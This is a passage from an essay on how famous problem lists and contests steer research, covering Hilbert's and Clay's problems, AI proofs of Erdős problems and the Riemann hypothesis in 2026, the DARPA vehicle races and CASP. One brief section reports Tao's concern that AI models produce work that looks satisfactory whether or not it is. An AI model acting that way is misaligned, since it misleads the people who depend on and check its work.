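Gray also emphasizes where the list came from. Göttingen had the world's leading mathematics department, so "it's not just the problems, it's the place and the person." This agrees with the earlier suggestion that researchers without a reputation can hardly get anyone to read a new problem. It also makes the list's quality harder to judge, since a worse list from Hilbert might have drawn almost as much attention. Hilbert does not seem to have pushed the list on the people around him. *The Hilbert Challenge* (Graves 2001), a review of Gray's book of the same name,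 mentions his restraint in suggesting the problems to his own students.

Grattan-Guinness is more critical. Otto Blumenthal, Hilbert's first doctoral student, wrote that few of the problems came from the general state of mathematics or from other people's research, and Grattan-Guinness agrees that the selection was personal. Hilbert read Italian badly and largely missed the achievements of Italian geometers. He passed over electromagnetism, although a Göttingen colleague had just surveyed it. Grattan-Guinness excuses the lack of problems in matrix theory, mathematical statistics and mathematical logic as such, because few mathematicians worked in those fields in 1900. The omission of functional analysis, which treats collections of functions as sets with their own structure, is stranger, because ideas for it were already circulating and Hilbert himself worked intensively in the area a few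 years later.

All four became large fields without being on the list, and some of them helped people solve problems that were on it. Henri Poincaré, the other leading mathematician of the day, surveyed the future of mathematics in 1908 without mentioning any of Hilbert's problems.

Grattan-Guinness suspects that the glamour of Hilbert's list distorted mathematicians' priorities somewhat, but his evidence does not show this. Statistics and functional analysis, which the list omitted, should have struggled if the problems had drawn many people away from them. Instead they flourished, which shows that a field can grow without a famous problem.

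Hilbert was also a poor judge of difficulty, so a community that ranked its problems by his sense of what was within reach would have ranked them badly. According to Graves, he expected the Riemann hypothesis, and perhaps Fermat's Last Theorem, to be proved before his seventh problem, which concerns numbers such as 2 raised to the power √2, was solved. Aleksandr Gelfond and Theodor Schneider solved the seventh problem in 1934. Fermat's Last Theorem was not proved until the 1990s, and the Riemann hypothesis, part of Hilbert's eighth problem, was not proved until November 2026, with the help of AI.

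### Later lists and the million-dollar problems

Few later mathematicians tried to repeat what Hilbert had done. John von Neumann accepted an invitation to speak on unsolved problems at the Amsterdam congress of 1954, but told the audience that he would be foolish to try to match Hilbert. *Unsolved problems in mathematics* (2001) notes that his address went unpublished. Steve Smale drew up a list of 18 problems in 1998, after Vladimir Arnold asked several mathematicians to propose problems for the new century.

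In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven problems. Experts wrote an official statement of each problem, and the institute published detailed rules for the award. Scientific American's *Hilbert Walked so the Clay Mathematics Institute Could Run* at first compares Hilbert's list to a term paper thrown together at the last minute, but comes to the view that Hilbert's messier problems helped mathematicians work out what the right questions were.

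Open-ended problems and precisely stated prize problems have different weaknesses. Hilbert's 23rd problem is to further develop the calculus of variations, the branch of mathematics that finds the best curve or surface for some purpose. No institute could offer a prize for that, because nobody could say when it had been solved. The subject still developed a great deal, partly because Hilbert had drawn attention to it. When a problem is stated precisely, everyone knows when to award the prize, but someone who discovers that a different question is better wins nothing.

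The institute reduced this risk by choosing problems that mathematicians already thought important. Four of the seven were on Smale's list, and the Riemann hypothesis had also been on Hilbert's. One of the other three is to construct rigorously the quantum theories that physicists use for particle forces, and to prove a result about the lightest particles they allow. This resembles Hilbert's sixth problem, but the official statement specifies which properties the construction must have.

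Because the problems were already famous, the effect of the prize money is hard to judge. Grigori Perelman proved the Poincaré conjecture, about the shape of three-dimensional spaces, in 2002–03. He used a method Richard Hamilton had introduced in 1982, and he refused the prize.

### Research programmes that describe a structure

Some mathematicians have organized research by describing a structure that ought to exist and leaving others to build it. André Weil did this in 1949 with conjectures about counting solutions to equations.

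The equation *y*² = *x*³ + *x* has four solutions in arithmetic modulo 5, which keeps only remainders after division by 5. This count includes one solution "at infinity" by convention. Larger number systems, with 25 elements, 125 elements and so on, extend arithmetic modulo 5, and the first count determines the number of solutions in each of them. There are 32 solutions in the system with 25 elements and 148 in the one with 125. Weil proved that similar patterns hold for all curves and conjectured that they also hold for equations with more unknowns.

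He also noticed that the pattern resembled a formula from topology, the study of properties that shapes keep when they are stretched but not torn. Topologists use invariants called cohomology to count the points that a transformation leaves in place. If someone could define cohomology for these finite number systems, most of the conjectures would follow. Weil had given mathematicians specific statements to prove and a rough idea of the tool they needed.

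In the 1960s Alexander Grothendieck and his collaborators built the tool, and rebuilt much of algebraic geometry in the process. One conjecture, about the size of certain numbers in the counting formula, remained unproved. Grothendieck had sketched a further theory that would have implied it almost automatically, but in 1973 his former student Pierre Deligne proved it without that theory. Deligne's proof completed the programme if the goal was the solution counts, but if the goal was the whole structure Grothendieck had in mind, the proof let the field stop early.

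Robert Langlands proposed a much broader programme in a 1967 letter to Weil. In the example above, the count modulo 5 is 2 less than 5 + 1. The differences between p + 1 and the count modulo p, for every prime p, are coefficients of a *modular form*, a function with an unusual amount of symmetry. Langlands conjectured a huge family of such matches between number theory and the analysis of symmetric functions.

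Mathematicians solved Fermat's problem by working on one of these matches. In the 1980s Gerhard Frey suggested, and Kenneth Ribet proved, that any solution of Fermat's equation would produce a curve with no matching modular form. In 1994 Andrew Wiles, with help from Richard Taylor, proved that every curve of the relevant type has a match, so Fermat's equation has no solution.

Hilbert thought that people who look for methods without a definite problem in mind mostly look in vain. Weil's and Langlands's programmes largely fit this view, because both contain many definite special cases on which people can test a method. But they do badly on Hilbert's test that a good problem should be clear enough to explain to a person in the street. Newcomers need years of study before they can follow the main conjectures, and outsiders have trouble seeing why a partial result deserves credit.

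### How long conjectures last

Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, written for the research group AI Impacts, gives a rough estimate of how long conjectures stay open. The group collected conjectures from Wikipedia in 2014, recorded when they were posed and resolved, and updated the list in 2020. It then estimated the share still open after a given number of years, using a standard method that accounts for unresolved cases. The results fit an exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years.

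On that curve, a conjecture has about a 6% chance of being resolved within ten years and a 21% chance within a forty-year career. These chances don't depend on its age, so a century-old conjecture is as likely to be resolved in the next decade as a new one.

The data have opposing biases. People may forget old conjectures that nobody solved, which would make the half-life look too short. They also remember a conjecture partly because it was hard, which makes the half-life look too long. Few data points come from the later part of the curve. The figures also predate the AI proofs of 2026, and they concern famous conjectures, so they may not apply well to smaller questions such as the hundreds that Paul Erdős posed.

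Even if the half-life estimate is off by a factor of two, most people who take up a famous conjecture will retire before anyone settles it. A field organized around such problems must therefore make most of its progress through partial results and by-products.

### What one list can show

The history of Hilbert's list shows that a wrong guess about a problem's answer can still lead to a new field, as with the consistency of arithmetic, and that a hopelessly broad problem can contain a good narrow one. Like any single case history, it cannot show how much difference the list itself made.

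Comparing problems within the list is a little more informative, because all 23 had the same author and the same prestige. In 2026, the Simons Foundation classed seven simply as resolved. Two of these were among the ten that Hilbert presented in Paris, and five were among the thirteen that appeared only in print. So the problems he presented in person have not been settled more often, though he may have picked the deeper ones for the lecture.

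Two more problems form a rough comparison group. Hilbert praised Fermat's Last Theorem and the three-body problem at the start of his address but put neither on his list. Both still attracted first-rate mathematicians throughout the twentieth century. However, they were already famous in 1900, so they are weak evidence of what a place on the list would have done for an obscure problem.

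## Case history: famous problems answered by AI in 2026

People working on Hilbert's problems usually had to invent new methods before they could find an answer, so their work produced both. In 2026, AI systems began to answer famous problems with much less human work. Mathematicians had asked for these answers for decades, so their reactions to getting them are evidence of what else they had wanted.

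### Tao's five statements of the goal

The mathematician Terence Tao took up the question in July 2026 at the International Congress of Mathematicians, the same series of meetings where Hilbert had presented his problems. In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Tao (2026) writes that mathematicians aim to solve problems, develop theories, understand the world, keep a community going and train their successors. In the past, progress on one aim usually helped with the others. When someone solved a hard problem with a new technique, a community would form around the technique and students would learn it. Mathematicians could therefore treat solved problems as a proxy for the other aims and leave those aims unstated.

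Goodhart's law suggests that this proxy will fail once people pursue it hard enough. Tao gives two reasons to expect AI to cause this failure: models are unusually good at producing work that looks satisfactory whether or not it is, and AI companies profit from achievements that are easy to announce.

Tao then tries to write down what mathematicians want from problem solving. His first version of the goal is to solve as many unsolved problems as possible. Taken literally, this rewards wrong solutions, and mathematicians already regularly get supposed proofs of the Riemann hypothesis by email. The second version adds that someone must verify the solutions. Computers can do much of that work, but nobody may understand the verified proof, not even the people who prompted the AI for it. So the third version adds that authors must explain their results clearly enough for other mathematicians to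 understand.

A polished text in which every step looks equally easy is pleasant to read but hard to learn from. Authors who struggled with a step usually leave traces, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, that show readers where to slow down. When he was young, Tao covered a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain with frustrated notes, and he came to understand Bourgain's way of thinking by fighting through such papers. His fourth statement therefore requires the community to digest and accept a result, which authors and their tools cannot do for it. The fifth requires the result to enter the definitive theory of its field. By then someone has stated it in its natural generality, connected it to related results and replaced its first proof with the right one. Tao considers this the slowest and most valuable stage.

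Anyone can count successes under the first statement, but success under the fifth may take decades to judge. Journals, prizes and hiring committees developed when correct proofs were scarce, and Tao expects them to work badly if proofs are produced faster than people can digest them. He suggests that people should publish a result only if they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it, even if a computer has checked the proof.

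In July, Tao treated capable AI as hypothetical, but by October, in *Math 2.0* (Tao, 2026), he treated it as something that already existed. He wrote that problem solving had been a largely accurate proxy while proofs were scarce, but had become a misaligned one.

### A private list that became a benchmark

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, posed thousands of problems and often offered small cash prizes for them. Thomas Bloom, now at the University of Manchester, found it hard to keep track of which ones people had solved, so in early 2023 he started a list for his own use. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* recounts that he put it on a website mainly so he could reach it from anywhere. He hoped modern methods would clear away the obscure problems and leave a core that marked the limits of mathematicians' knowledge. From the start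 of 2024 to August 2025, 111 problems on the list went from open to solved, some because somebody had found an old proof.

Bloom added a comment section in August 2025, and a community formed around it. One regular was Wouter van Doorn, who works for a customer-service company and had nearly finished a master's degree in mathematics. When he posted progress on a problem about sets of whole numbers, Tao replied that the argument had a flaw, and they went back and forth until van Doorn convinced him. The list had problems at every level of difficulty, and people could quickly learn from the comments whether they were making progress, so newcomers whom a university department would never have met had a way to start.

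The same features made the list useful for testing AI. In December 2025 two hobbyists in their early twenties, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, began giving batches of problems to a publicly available model. Their first apparent success was on a problem that Erdős himself had resolved in 1977, but in early January they obtained a new solution to another. AI companies then adopted the list as an informal *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks for comparing systems. In May 2026 a team at Google DeepMind reported that its best agent had solved 9 of the 353 open problems that someone had already written in formal logic, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. Most announcements that year left out how many problems the AI had failed to solve, which makes this 2.5% success rate sound modest by comparison.

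Noga Alon of Princeton, who had solved a few dozen Erdős problems over his career, stopped trying. "Once AI started to solve them, there is no point anymore," he told Quanta. His remark fits better with a desire for credit than with a desire for answers, which AI could provide sooner, or for insight, which he could still have looked for in the remaining problems. In the models of credit, a solution brings little credit if a machine could have produced it for a few hundred dollars. Van Doorn carried on because he enjoys taking proofs from AI, working out what they mean and rewriting them to be simpler and more general. Bloom sees more and more papers of 100 to 200 pages that nobody has read, not even the people who posted them.

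### The unit distance problem

In 1946, Erdős posed the problem of how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. In a square grid with unit spacing, each point away from the edge has 4 partners at distance 1. Shrinking the grid to a fifth of its size raises this to 12, because points that were 5 apart are now 1 apart, and 5² + 0² and 3² + 4² both equal 25. With better choices of scale, the number of partners per point grows with *n*, but more slowly than any fixed power of *n*. Mathematicians generally believed Erdős's conjecture that no arrangement could do much better.

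On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. In the model's arrangements, the average number of partners does grow like a fixed power of *n*. The construction uses algebraic number theory, which nobody had successfully applied to this problem.

OpenAI arranged for mathematicians to study the proof before the announcement. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) reports that a group including Alon, Bloom and Timothy Gowers posted a shorter version the same day, checked it, and traced its main ideas to earlier work by number theorists. Others improved the result within weeks.

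Bloom and three colleagues then used related techniques on another Erdős conjecture, about sums and products. The set {1, 2, 3, 4} has 7 different sums of two members and 9 different products, counting pairs of a number with itself. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} has 10 sums but only 7 products. The conjecture is that in a large set at least one of these counts must be close to the maximum. The four mathematicians found sets of real numbers for which both counts grow more slowly than that, which left the conjecture open only for whole numbers.

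An answer from AI can leave by-products much as a human answer does. The model supplied the first proof, and people took it most of the way through Tao's later stages in a few weeks. They could do this because the argument was short enough to read and the right experts had agreed to read it.

### 372 problems and the quasi-Riemann hypothesis

On 6 October, OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model fully solved 63% of them and solved special cases of another 27%. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ordinary use of the company's premium chatbot.

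No group of experts could digest all of this in a day. Roman Sauer, a mathematician who contributed comments to Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), was stunned to find a favorite trick of his in the solutions to two unrelated problems. theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes Melissa Lee of Monash University about a senior colleague who was less happy. He saw that the model had solved one of his favorite problems and tried to read the paper, but found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

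Number theorists did make the effort for the most important result, a proof of the *quasi-Riemann hypothesis*. Mathematicians have a formula that estimates how many prime numbers lie below a number *x*. Under the Riemann hypothesis, the estimate is in effect never wrong by much more than the square root of *x*. For *x* = 10¹⁰⁰, that allows an error of around 10⁵⁰. Under the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, the error only has to stay below *x* raised to some fixed power less than 1. If the power were 0.9, the error could reach 10⁹⁰, which is still tiny compared with the roughly 4 × 10⁹⁷ primes below *x*. Until October, nobody had proved this for any power below 1.

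In Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said that most consequences of the full Riemann hypothesis already follow from the weaker quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians had long expected a proof to require new concepts, but the AI's proof combined old ideas in a way nobody had noticed. Some of those ideas came from Radziwiłł and from Alexander Dunn of Georgia Tech, so both were well placed to explain the proof.

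Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, which describes a set of open problems for tracking AI, notes that up to July 2026 even the most impressive AI results had applied known techniques. Experts can understand such proofs faster because they already know the techniques. But people who had valued a problem because they thought solving it would require new theory were disappointed, and would have been disappointed by the same proof from a human.

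### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. It is about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms or from earlier steps. Breitner explains in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that users also run important proofs through independently written checkers, since two programs are unlikely to share the same bug.

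Lean cannot check whether a formal statement means what mathematicians intended. Kallel and El Louadi measured how much people still had to read to check this for ten results that OpenAI had published in August with Lean proofs. The proofs took up 20.6 megabytes and the statements only 55.6 kilobytes, but the statements relied on 218 definitions that the model had written itself. A reader had to know both Lean and the subject very well to confirm that these definitions matched the standard ones. Unlike in May, nobody had prepared a human digest. A month later, people were still arguing about one of the ten results, even though commentators had found an apparent mistake in the critique that started the argument.

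The Riemann proof avoided this trouble because Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics in Lean, already contained an expert-vetted statement of the hypothesis. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people compiled the code within a day, and two separate tools confirmed that it proves exactly that statement. Several checkers accepted the proof, including two that come with formal proofs of their reliability.

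Mathematicians therefore knew within a day that the Riemann hypothesis is true. But Kevin Buzzard, a leading advocate of Lean, said, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*). Alpöge had released only code because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

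Knowing that the Riemann hypothesis is true was useful even to mathematicians who did not understand the proof. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, points out that mathematicians had proved hundreds of results of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then …". The proof made all of them unconditional at once. But mathematicians already believed the hypothesis and had worked out these consequences, so the answer mostly confirmed what they expected.

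People began working on the explanation immediately, mostly with AI, and McBurnett lists what they had produced by the end of November. Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic cut the proof to about 300,000 lines. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo directed three AI systems to write a 265-page exposition and then a 45-page outline of the shorter proof. Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University produced a 73-page account that lists the steps it assumes without proof, and Bartosz Naskręcki built an interactive map of the argument. Within ten days, the company Axiom had extended the method to related hypotheses about families of number systems, assuming three published theorems.

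Few mathematicians would have bothered with any of this after 21 November if they had wanted only to know whether the hypothesis was true. The Clay Mathematics Institute also seems unsure what it was asking for. Its president, Martin Bridson, says in Forshaw (2026), *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, that the rules of its $1 million prize predate AI and that the institute has not decided whether to pay.

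### Running out of good problems

Within a few months in 2026, AI systems, or people with heavy help from them, solved dozens of open problems. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) calls this unprecedented in the history of science. The closest parallel djbinder finds is Go, where programs overtook the best professionals. The parallel is imperfect because Go players can still compete with one another however strong the programs become, whereas a mathematical problem is no longer open once anyone has solved it.

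Tao (2026) worries that mathematics could run short of good questions, and compares it to a country that is short of drinking water although it is surrounded by ocean. Anyone can ask for the digit of pi at some enormous position, but nobody would learn anything from the answer. Useful problems, much as Hilbert said, lie just beyond what known techniques can do. Mathematicians used to find them by noticing where their techniques failed. AI has made many hard problems easy, but it is unclear which ones remain hard, partly because AI companies do not publish their failures.

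A good problem is therefore valuable, and people have a reason to hide it. Tao (2026) warns that even a rumor that someone is working on a problem can now set off a huge AI effort to finish it before the original project has reached its potential. Guillen (2026) writes in *Happy, those able to know the causes of things* that, in the same week, Tristan Buckmaster announced a result with Alpöge about the equations of fluid flow and accused OpenAI of misconduct. The next day OpenAI announced its own result on the closely related Navier–Stokes equations.

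Lists of open problems are especially exposed to AI. *Mathematics in the Dark Forest* (Anderson, 2026) calls such a list "a bullseye painted on your field". Anderson, a professor at Ohio State University, gave two commercial models three problems from a list in algebraic combinatorics. Senior mathematicians had published the problems partly to give students something to aim at. Anderson gave the models no mathematical help, only encouragement to keep going, and within a couple of hours they had written papers with solutions to two of the problems. Anderson had not checked the papers carefully but would once have considered them worth sending to referees.

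Some students are already losing interest. *AI, Mathematics, Education, and a public goods problem* (Ranade, 2026) describes a once highly motivated student who no longer felt like making any effort, since models could do everything from a prompt. A few conversations in one professor's office cannot show how common this is. But trained people are among the main by-products of an organizing problem, and a field would notice a shortage only years later.

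Zhao (2026), in *AI接管数学解题*, an essay about AI taking over mathematical problem solving, questions mathematicians' sense of which problems are good. AlphaGo Zero learned Go without any human games and found better strategies than people had, and Zhao suggests that taste in problems could likewise be a habit particular to humans. The comparison has a weakness, though, because mathematics has no score to show which problems are better, as Go does for strategies.

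### Empty answers or raw material

The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should be something people can grasp and share. Mathematicians can in principle go through an ordinary proof themselves, but with 17 million lines of code they have to trust the checkers. Lehalle (2026) adds in *When Proofs Are Abundant, What Is a Paper For?* that mathematicians chose problems such as Navier–Stokes for what they expected to learn by working on them, and that they learn none of it from a Lean script.

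A proof that mathematicians can read, share and discuss may still be wrong. On the day Alpöge released his code, Alessandro Masullo's 940-page attempted proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI, also became public. About ninety people and their AI agents translated it into Lean and found 293 statements that were false as printed. They also found that one essential step was equivalent to the hypothesis itself, so the text did not prove it.

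Others see the AI proofs as a starting point. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the ideas in OpenAI's 372 papers could do many new things with them. Alpöge thinks that mathematicians still lack the right concepts, and that real difficulty in a proof is a sign of a bad setup. On that view, the length of the Riemann proof shows where to look for better definitions. Kummer's ideal numbers entered number theory this way, but the process took decades, and the Riemann proof is two weeks old.

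Some of the complaints probably reflect hurt pride or fear for jobs, but mathematicians praised understanding long before AI solved famous problems. Hilbert praised Fermat's problem for its by-products in 1900, and Tao quotes a 1994 essay in which William Thurston measured success in mathematics by whether it helps people think more clearly.

Axiom's extension of the Riemann proof is harder to fit into the argument. The company reused the proof's method within ten days, before mathematicians had agreed on why it works. If AI systems can keep doing this, proving new theorems will not require human understanding, and mathematicians who want understanding will have to argue that it is part of the goal.

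## Case histories: DARPA's vehicle races and the protein structure contest

Engineers and biologists often can't judge a proposed answer until somebody builds a test for it, whereas mathematicians can usually judge one from the proof alone. DARPA ran such tests for driverless vehicles between 2004 and 2007, and a group of biologists has run them for protein shapes since 1994. Many people credit these contests with moving both fields toward a hard target.

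### Three races

In a defense law for 2001, Congress set a goal that a third of the armed forces' operational ground combat vehicles be unmanned by 2015. Chris Urmson, who worked on Carnegie Mellon University's entries, recalls in *Progress in Self-Driving Vehicles* (Urmson, 2015) that in 2002 the National Research Council judged the goal unachievable. DARPA announced its first race, the Grand Challenge, the following year.

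| | 2004 | 2005 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course | 142 miles of desert | 132 miles of desert | about 60 miles of streets on a former air base |
| Prize | $1 million | $2 million | $2 million, $1 million and $500,000 |
| Applicants | 106 | 195 | 89 |
| Starters | 15 | 23 | 11 |
| Finishers | 0 | 5 | 6 |

In the desert races, a vehicle had to drive itself to the finish in under ten hours, and the fastest would win. The best vehicle of 2004, from Carnegie Mellon, covered about 7.5 miles before it took a hairpin turn too fast. Another went into reverse when it reached sagebrush. Nobody won the prize, and the next day DARPA announced a second race.

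DARPA (2006) describes the second race in a report to Congress. Of the 195 teams that applied, 160 were new. Staff visited 118 teams and watched each vehicle make three runs around obstacles on a 200-meter course. They then put 43 teams through a week of trials at a speedway, where a tunnel blocked the satellite signal, and sent the best 23 to the desert. Teams couldn't charge their costs to government contracts, and each had to hand in a technical paper, which DARPA published. DARPA closed the area to teams in July and revealed the route only two hours before the start.

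Four vehicles finished within ten hours, and a fifth, a 15-ton truck, finished the next day. Twenty-two of the 23 vehicles went farther than the best vehicle of 2004. DARPA spent about $7.8 million on the event, plus the prize.

The third race, the Urban Challenge, added traffic. Vehicles had to merge, park and take turns at four-way stops while 30 cars with professional drivers moved around them. DARPA gave the finalists a map two days ahead but told them which checkpoints to visit only five minutes before they set off. Urmson, Baker and colleagues (2009), in *Autonomous Driving in Traffic*, report that their winning car, Boss, finished about 19 minutes faster than Stanford University's. Three of the six finishers needed some human help. Boss drove two unnecessary miles because it twice registered an empty lane as blocked by traffic. The course had no pedestrians, traffic lights or bumper-to-bumper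 traffic.

### How the 2005 winner worked

DARPA told teams before the desert races that an ordinary four-wheel-drive pickup could physically manage the course. The Stanford team therefore treated the race as a software problem. It fitted a Volkswagen, named Stanley, with five laser range finders, a camera and six computers.

*Stanley* (Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues, 2006) describes a car whose lasers measured the ground ahead as it moved. If two nearby points differed in height by more than 15 centimeters, the software marked an obstacle. But the car pitched and rolled, and its estimate of its own tilt was never exact. An error of half a degree shifts the measured height of a point 30 meters away by about 26 centimeters, enough for the software to mark an obstacle on flat ground. In tests, it wrongly marked 12.6% of drivable ground as blocked.

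The team noticed that these errors grew with the time between the two measurements, so it programmed the software to require stronger evidence of an obstacle when the measurements were further apart. To set the thresholds, a person drove the car over clear ground. The software labeled the car's track as drivable and the strips on either side as obstacles, then adjusted the thresholds to tell them apart. The share of drivable ground it marked as blocked fell to 0.002%.

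The lasers could detect obstacles only about 22 meters ahead, which was safe up to 25 miles per hour, but the team expected to need 35. It therefore used a camera to look farther ahead. The software learned the colors of a patch of ground that the lasers had found clear, then looked for the same colors farther away, often out to 70 meters. It updated the colors continuously and could adapt from pavement to grass in under a second. If the camera found no clear path for 40 meters, the car slowed to 25 miles per hour so that it could rely on the lasers. Without the camera, Stanley would have taken about 7 hours and 5 minutes instead of 6 hours and 54 minutes, and might have lost.

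In the narrowest mountain pass, Stanley drove on average 66 centimeters to the right of the map's official center line, and Thrun and colleagues suspect that following that line would have been fatal in many places. The team also tested the car's reliability. In December 2004 it drove about a mile between failures that forced a person to intervene. By July it drove 20 miles between them, and it drove the last 418 miles before the qualifying trials without any such failure.

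The team still tailored the car to the race. The car had a radar that was very good at spotting large obstacles, such as abandoned vehicles, but its software kept causing problems. After seeing the qualifying course, the team decided that large obstacles were unlikely where the car would be going fast, and left the radar out. This was sensible in a race where officials stopped any slower vehicle before another passed it, but would have been risky on a public road. Boss carried several radars two years later.

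### From the desert to city streets

Sebastian Thrun, who led the Stanford team, went on to lead Google's car project, which began in 2009 and later became the company Waymo. Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute (2010) counted eight people with ties to the university, including Urmson, on Google's team of roughly 15. According to Shift Magazine (2019), Jesse Levinson, who developed algorithms for Stanford's 2007 car, co-founded the driverless-car company Zoox, and Edwin Olson, who worked on MIT's 2007 car, co-founded the shuttle company May Mobility.

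One of the most important by-products was a spinning sensor built from 64 lasers, which David Hall, whose company Velodyne made loudspeakers, entered in the 2005 race. His truck stopped after 26 miles and placed twelfth. By 2007 Velodyne was selling a version that took over a million distance measurements per second, and both Boss and Stanford's car used it as their main sensor. Hall could not have earned prize money for the sensor without winning, but by racing he showed it to the people most likely to buy it.

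The use of detailed maps also carried over from the races to Google's cars. In 2005 several teams added aerial images and other public data to DARPA's rough route. Google's cars later relied on detailed maps because a car with the lanes and intersections already mapped can devote more of its computing to detecting what has changed. Adding map data may look like a way to avoid the hard part of the problem, which was making a vehicle understand the ground in front of it, but it can still be a good method if the same data is available outside the contest.

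The races left most of the work on self-driving cars undone. In *Toward Robotic Cars*, Thrun calls the races far simpler than everyday driving and the vehicles "still far too unreliable for practical use". Waymo did not offer the general public rides without a safety driver until 2020, 13 years after the Urban Challenge. By September 2026 it served 14 cities, according to Compton (2026) in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. It completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California that month, but its cars carried no passenger for nearly half of their miles, as Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. It is unclear whether the business is profitable. Investors have valued Waymo at $126 billion, but the Alphabet division that includes it and several other ventures lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million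 in the third quarter, according to Hong (2026) in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*.

The military goal fared much worse. By 2015 American forces had thousands of small remote-controlled robots for jobs such as bomb disposal, but people still drove nearly all their ground combat vehicles. The military examples in DARPA's ten-year retrospective on the races (2014) were development projects, such as a driverless truck for the Marines.

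DARPA also changed the problem. Congress had written of "unmanned remotely controlled technology", but DARPA's rules banned remote control and required vehicles to make every decision themselves. This suited university robotics groups and, later, companies that wanted driverless taxis. An army that wanted to get soldiers out of trucks by 2015 might have done better with a contest for remote control over unreliable radio links. The races moved the field a long way toward driverless vehicles, but the target Congress had set went unmet.

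### Two DARPA projects that led to less

DARPA had tried to build a driverless vehicle before. Its Strategic Computing programme, which ran from 1983 to 1993 and cost about $1 billion, aimed at machine intelligence in general and used a few military applications to advance the research. One was the Autonomous Land Vehicle, an eight-wheeled machine the size of a van that the defense company Martin Marietta built near Denver. It followed a road at around 3 kilometers per hour in 1985 and reached about 20 kilometers per hour in 1987. Its vision system had trouble with shadows and changes in the light, and DARPA ended the project in the late 1980s.

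The vehicle was physically tested, as in the later races, but one contractor ran the tests on a familiar road, following a demonstration schedule that DARPA had fixed in advance. Engineers facing a demonstration deadline have good reason to tune the software for that road in that season. In their history of the programme, Alex Roland and Philip Shiman describe how the demonstrations competed with the research they were meant to encourage.

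Anyone who judged Strategic Computing in 1990 only by its vehicle would have missed its lasting contribution. The programme also supported a research van at Carnegie Mellon, on which Dean Pomerleau trained a neural network, a program that learns from examples, to steer by watching a human driver. By 1997, a later system of this kind, combined with an early radar, had driven vehicles thousands of miles on roads. Thrun and colleagues compare their own use of human driving to Pomerleau's.

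The DARPA Robotics Challenge came after the 2011 accident at the Fukushima nuclear plant, where radiation kept workers away from equipment they needed to reach. DARPA wanted robots that could work in such places. In the 2015 finals, 23 teams had an hour each to send a robot through eight tasks, including driving a car, opening a door, turning a valve, cutting a hole in a wall and climbing stairs. The teams knew all but one of the tasks beforehand. Human operators guided the robots over a connection that DARPA deliberately made unreliable.

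Three robots completed all eight tasks, and many others fell over. The winner, from the Korean university KAIST, could kneel and roll on wheels in its legs, so it did not have to balance for much of the course. The rules allowed this, and it would also be acceptable in a real rescue. The winner still took almost 45 minutes to do work that a healthy person could finish in a few.

No robot from the contest became a standard tool for disaster crews. Some participants went on to build humanoid robots for other work. Jerry Pratt, a leader of the team that came second, later became chief technology officer of the robot company Figure. The races of 2004 and 2005 would also have looked like a modest success if Google had not funded the later work for years. Few organizations buy disaster robots, while almost every adult in a rich country pays for transport, so a company had much more reason to finish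 the work on cars.

### How the protein contest works

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, and the chain folds into a particular shape that largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply, but measuring the shape is much harder and takes years for some proteins. So since the 1960s, biologists have wanted to compute the shape from the order.

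By the early 1990s several groups had reported success at predicting protein shapes, but usually for shapes they already knew. A researcher who knows the answer can adjust a method until it gives that answer, without meaning to cheat. John Moult and other biologists started the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, or CASP, in 1994 to prevent this.

CASP takes place every two years. Experimenters tell the organizers about proteins whose shapes they have measured but not published, or will soon measure. The organizers release only the order of each protein's amino acids. Teams usually have about three weeks to send in predictions, and fully automatic programs have three days. Independent assessors, who don't know which team made which prediction, then compare the predictions with the measured shapes. CASP offers no prize money. Machine-learning researchers use a similar arrangement,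 called the common task framework, with shared data, a hidden test set and an automatic score.

The main score is the *global distance test*. A program lays the predicted shape over the measured one and checks one atom in each amino acid. It finds the largest share of these atoms that it can bring within 1 ångström of their measured positions. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a meter, a little less than the width of a carbon atom. The program then does the same for 2, 4 and 8 ångströms and averages the four percentages. If they are 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%, the score is 70. Scores above about 90 are roughly as good as a measurement, since two laboratories that measure the same protein also get slightly different results.

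The global distance test gives partial credit. Suppose a team predicts both halves of a protein correctly but gets the hinge between them wrong, so that one half points in the wrong direction. The average error over all atoms would be very large, but the test would still give credit for one half. A team whose method partly works can therefore tell that it is making progress.

### Slow years and two jumps

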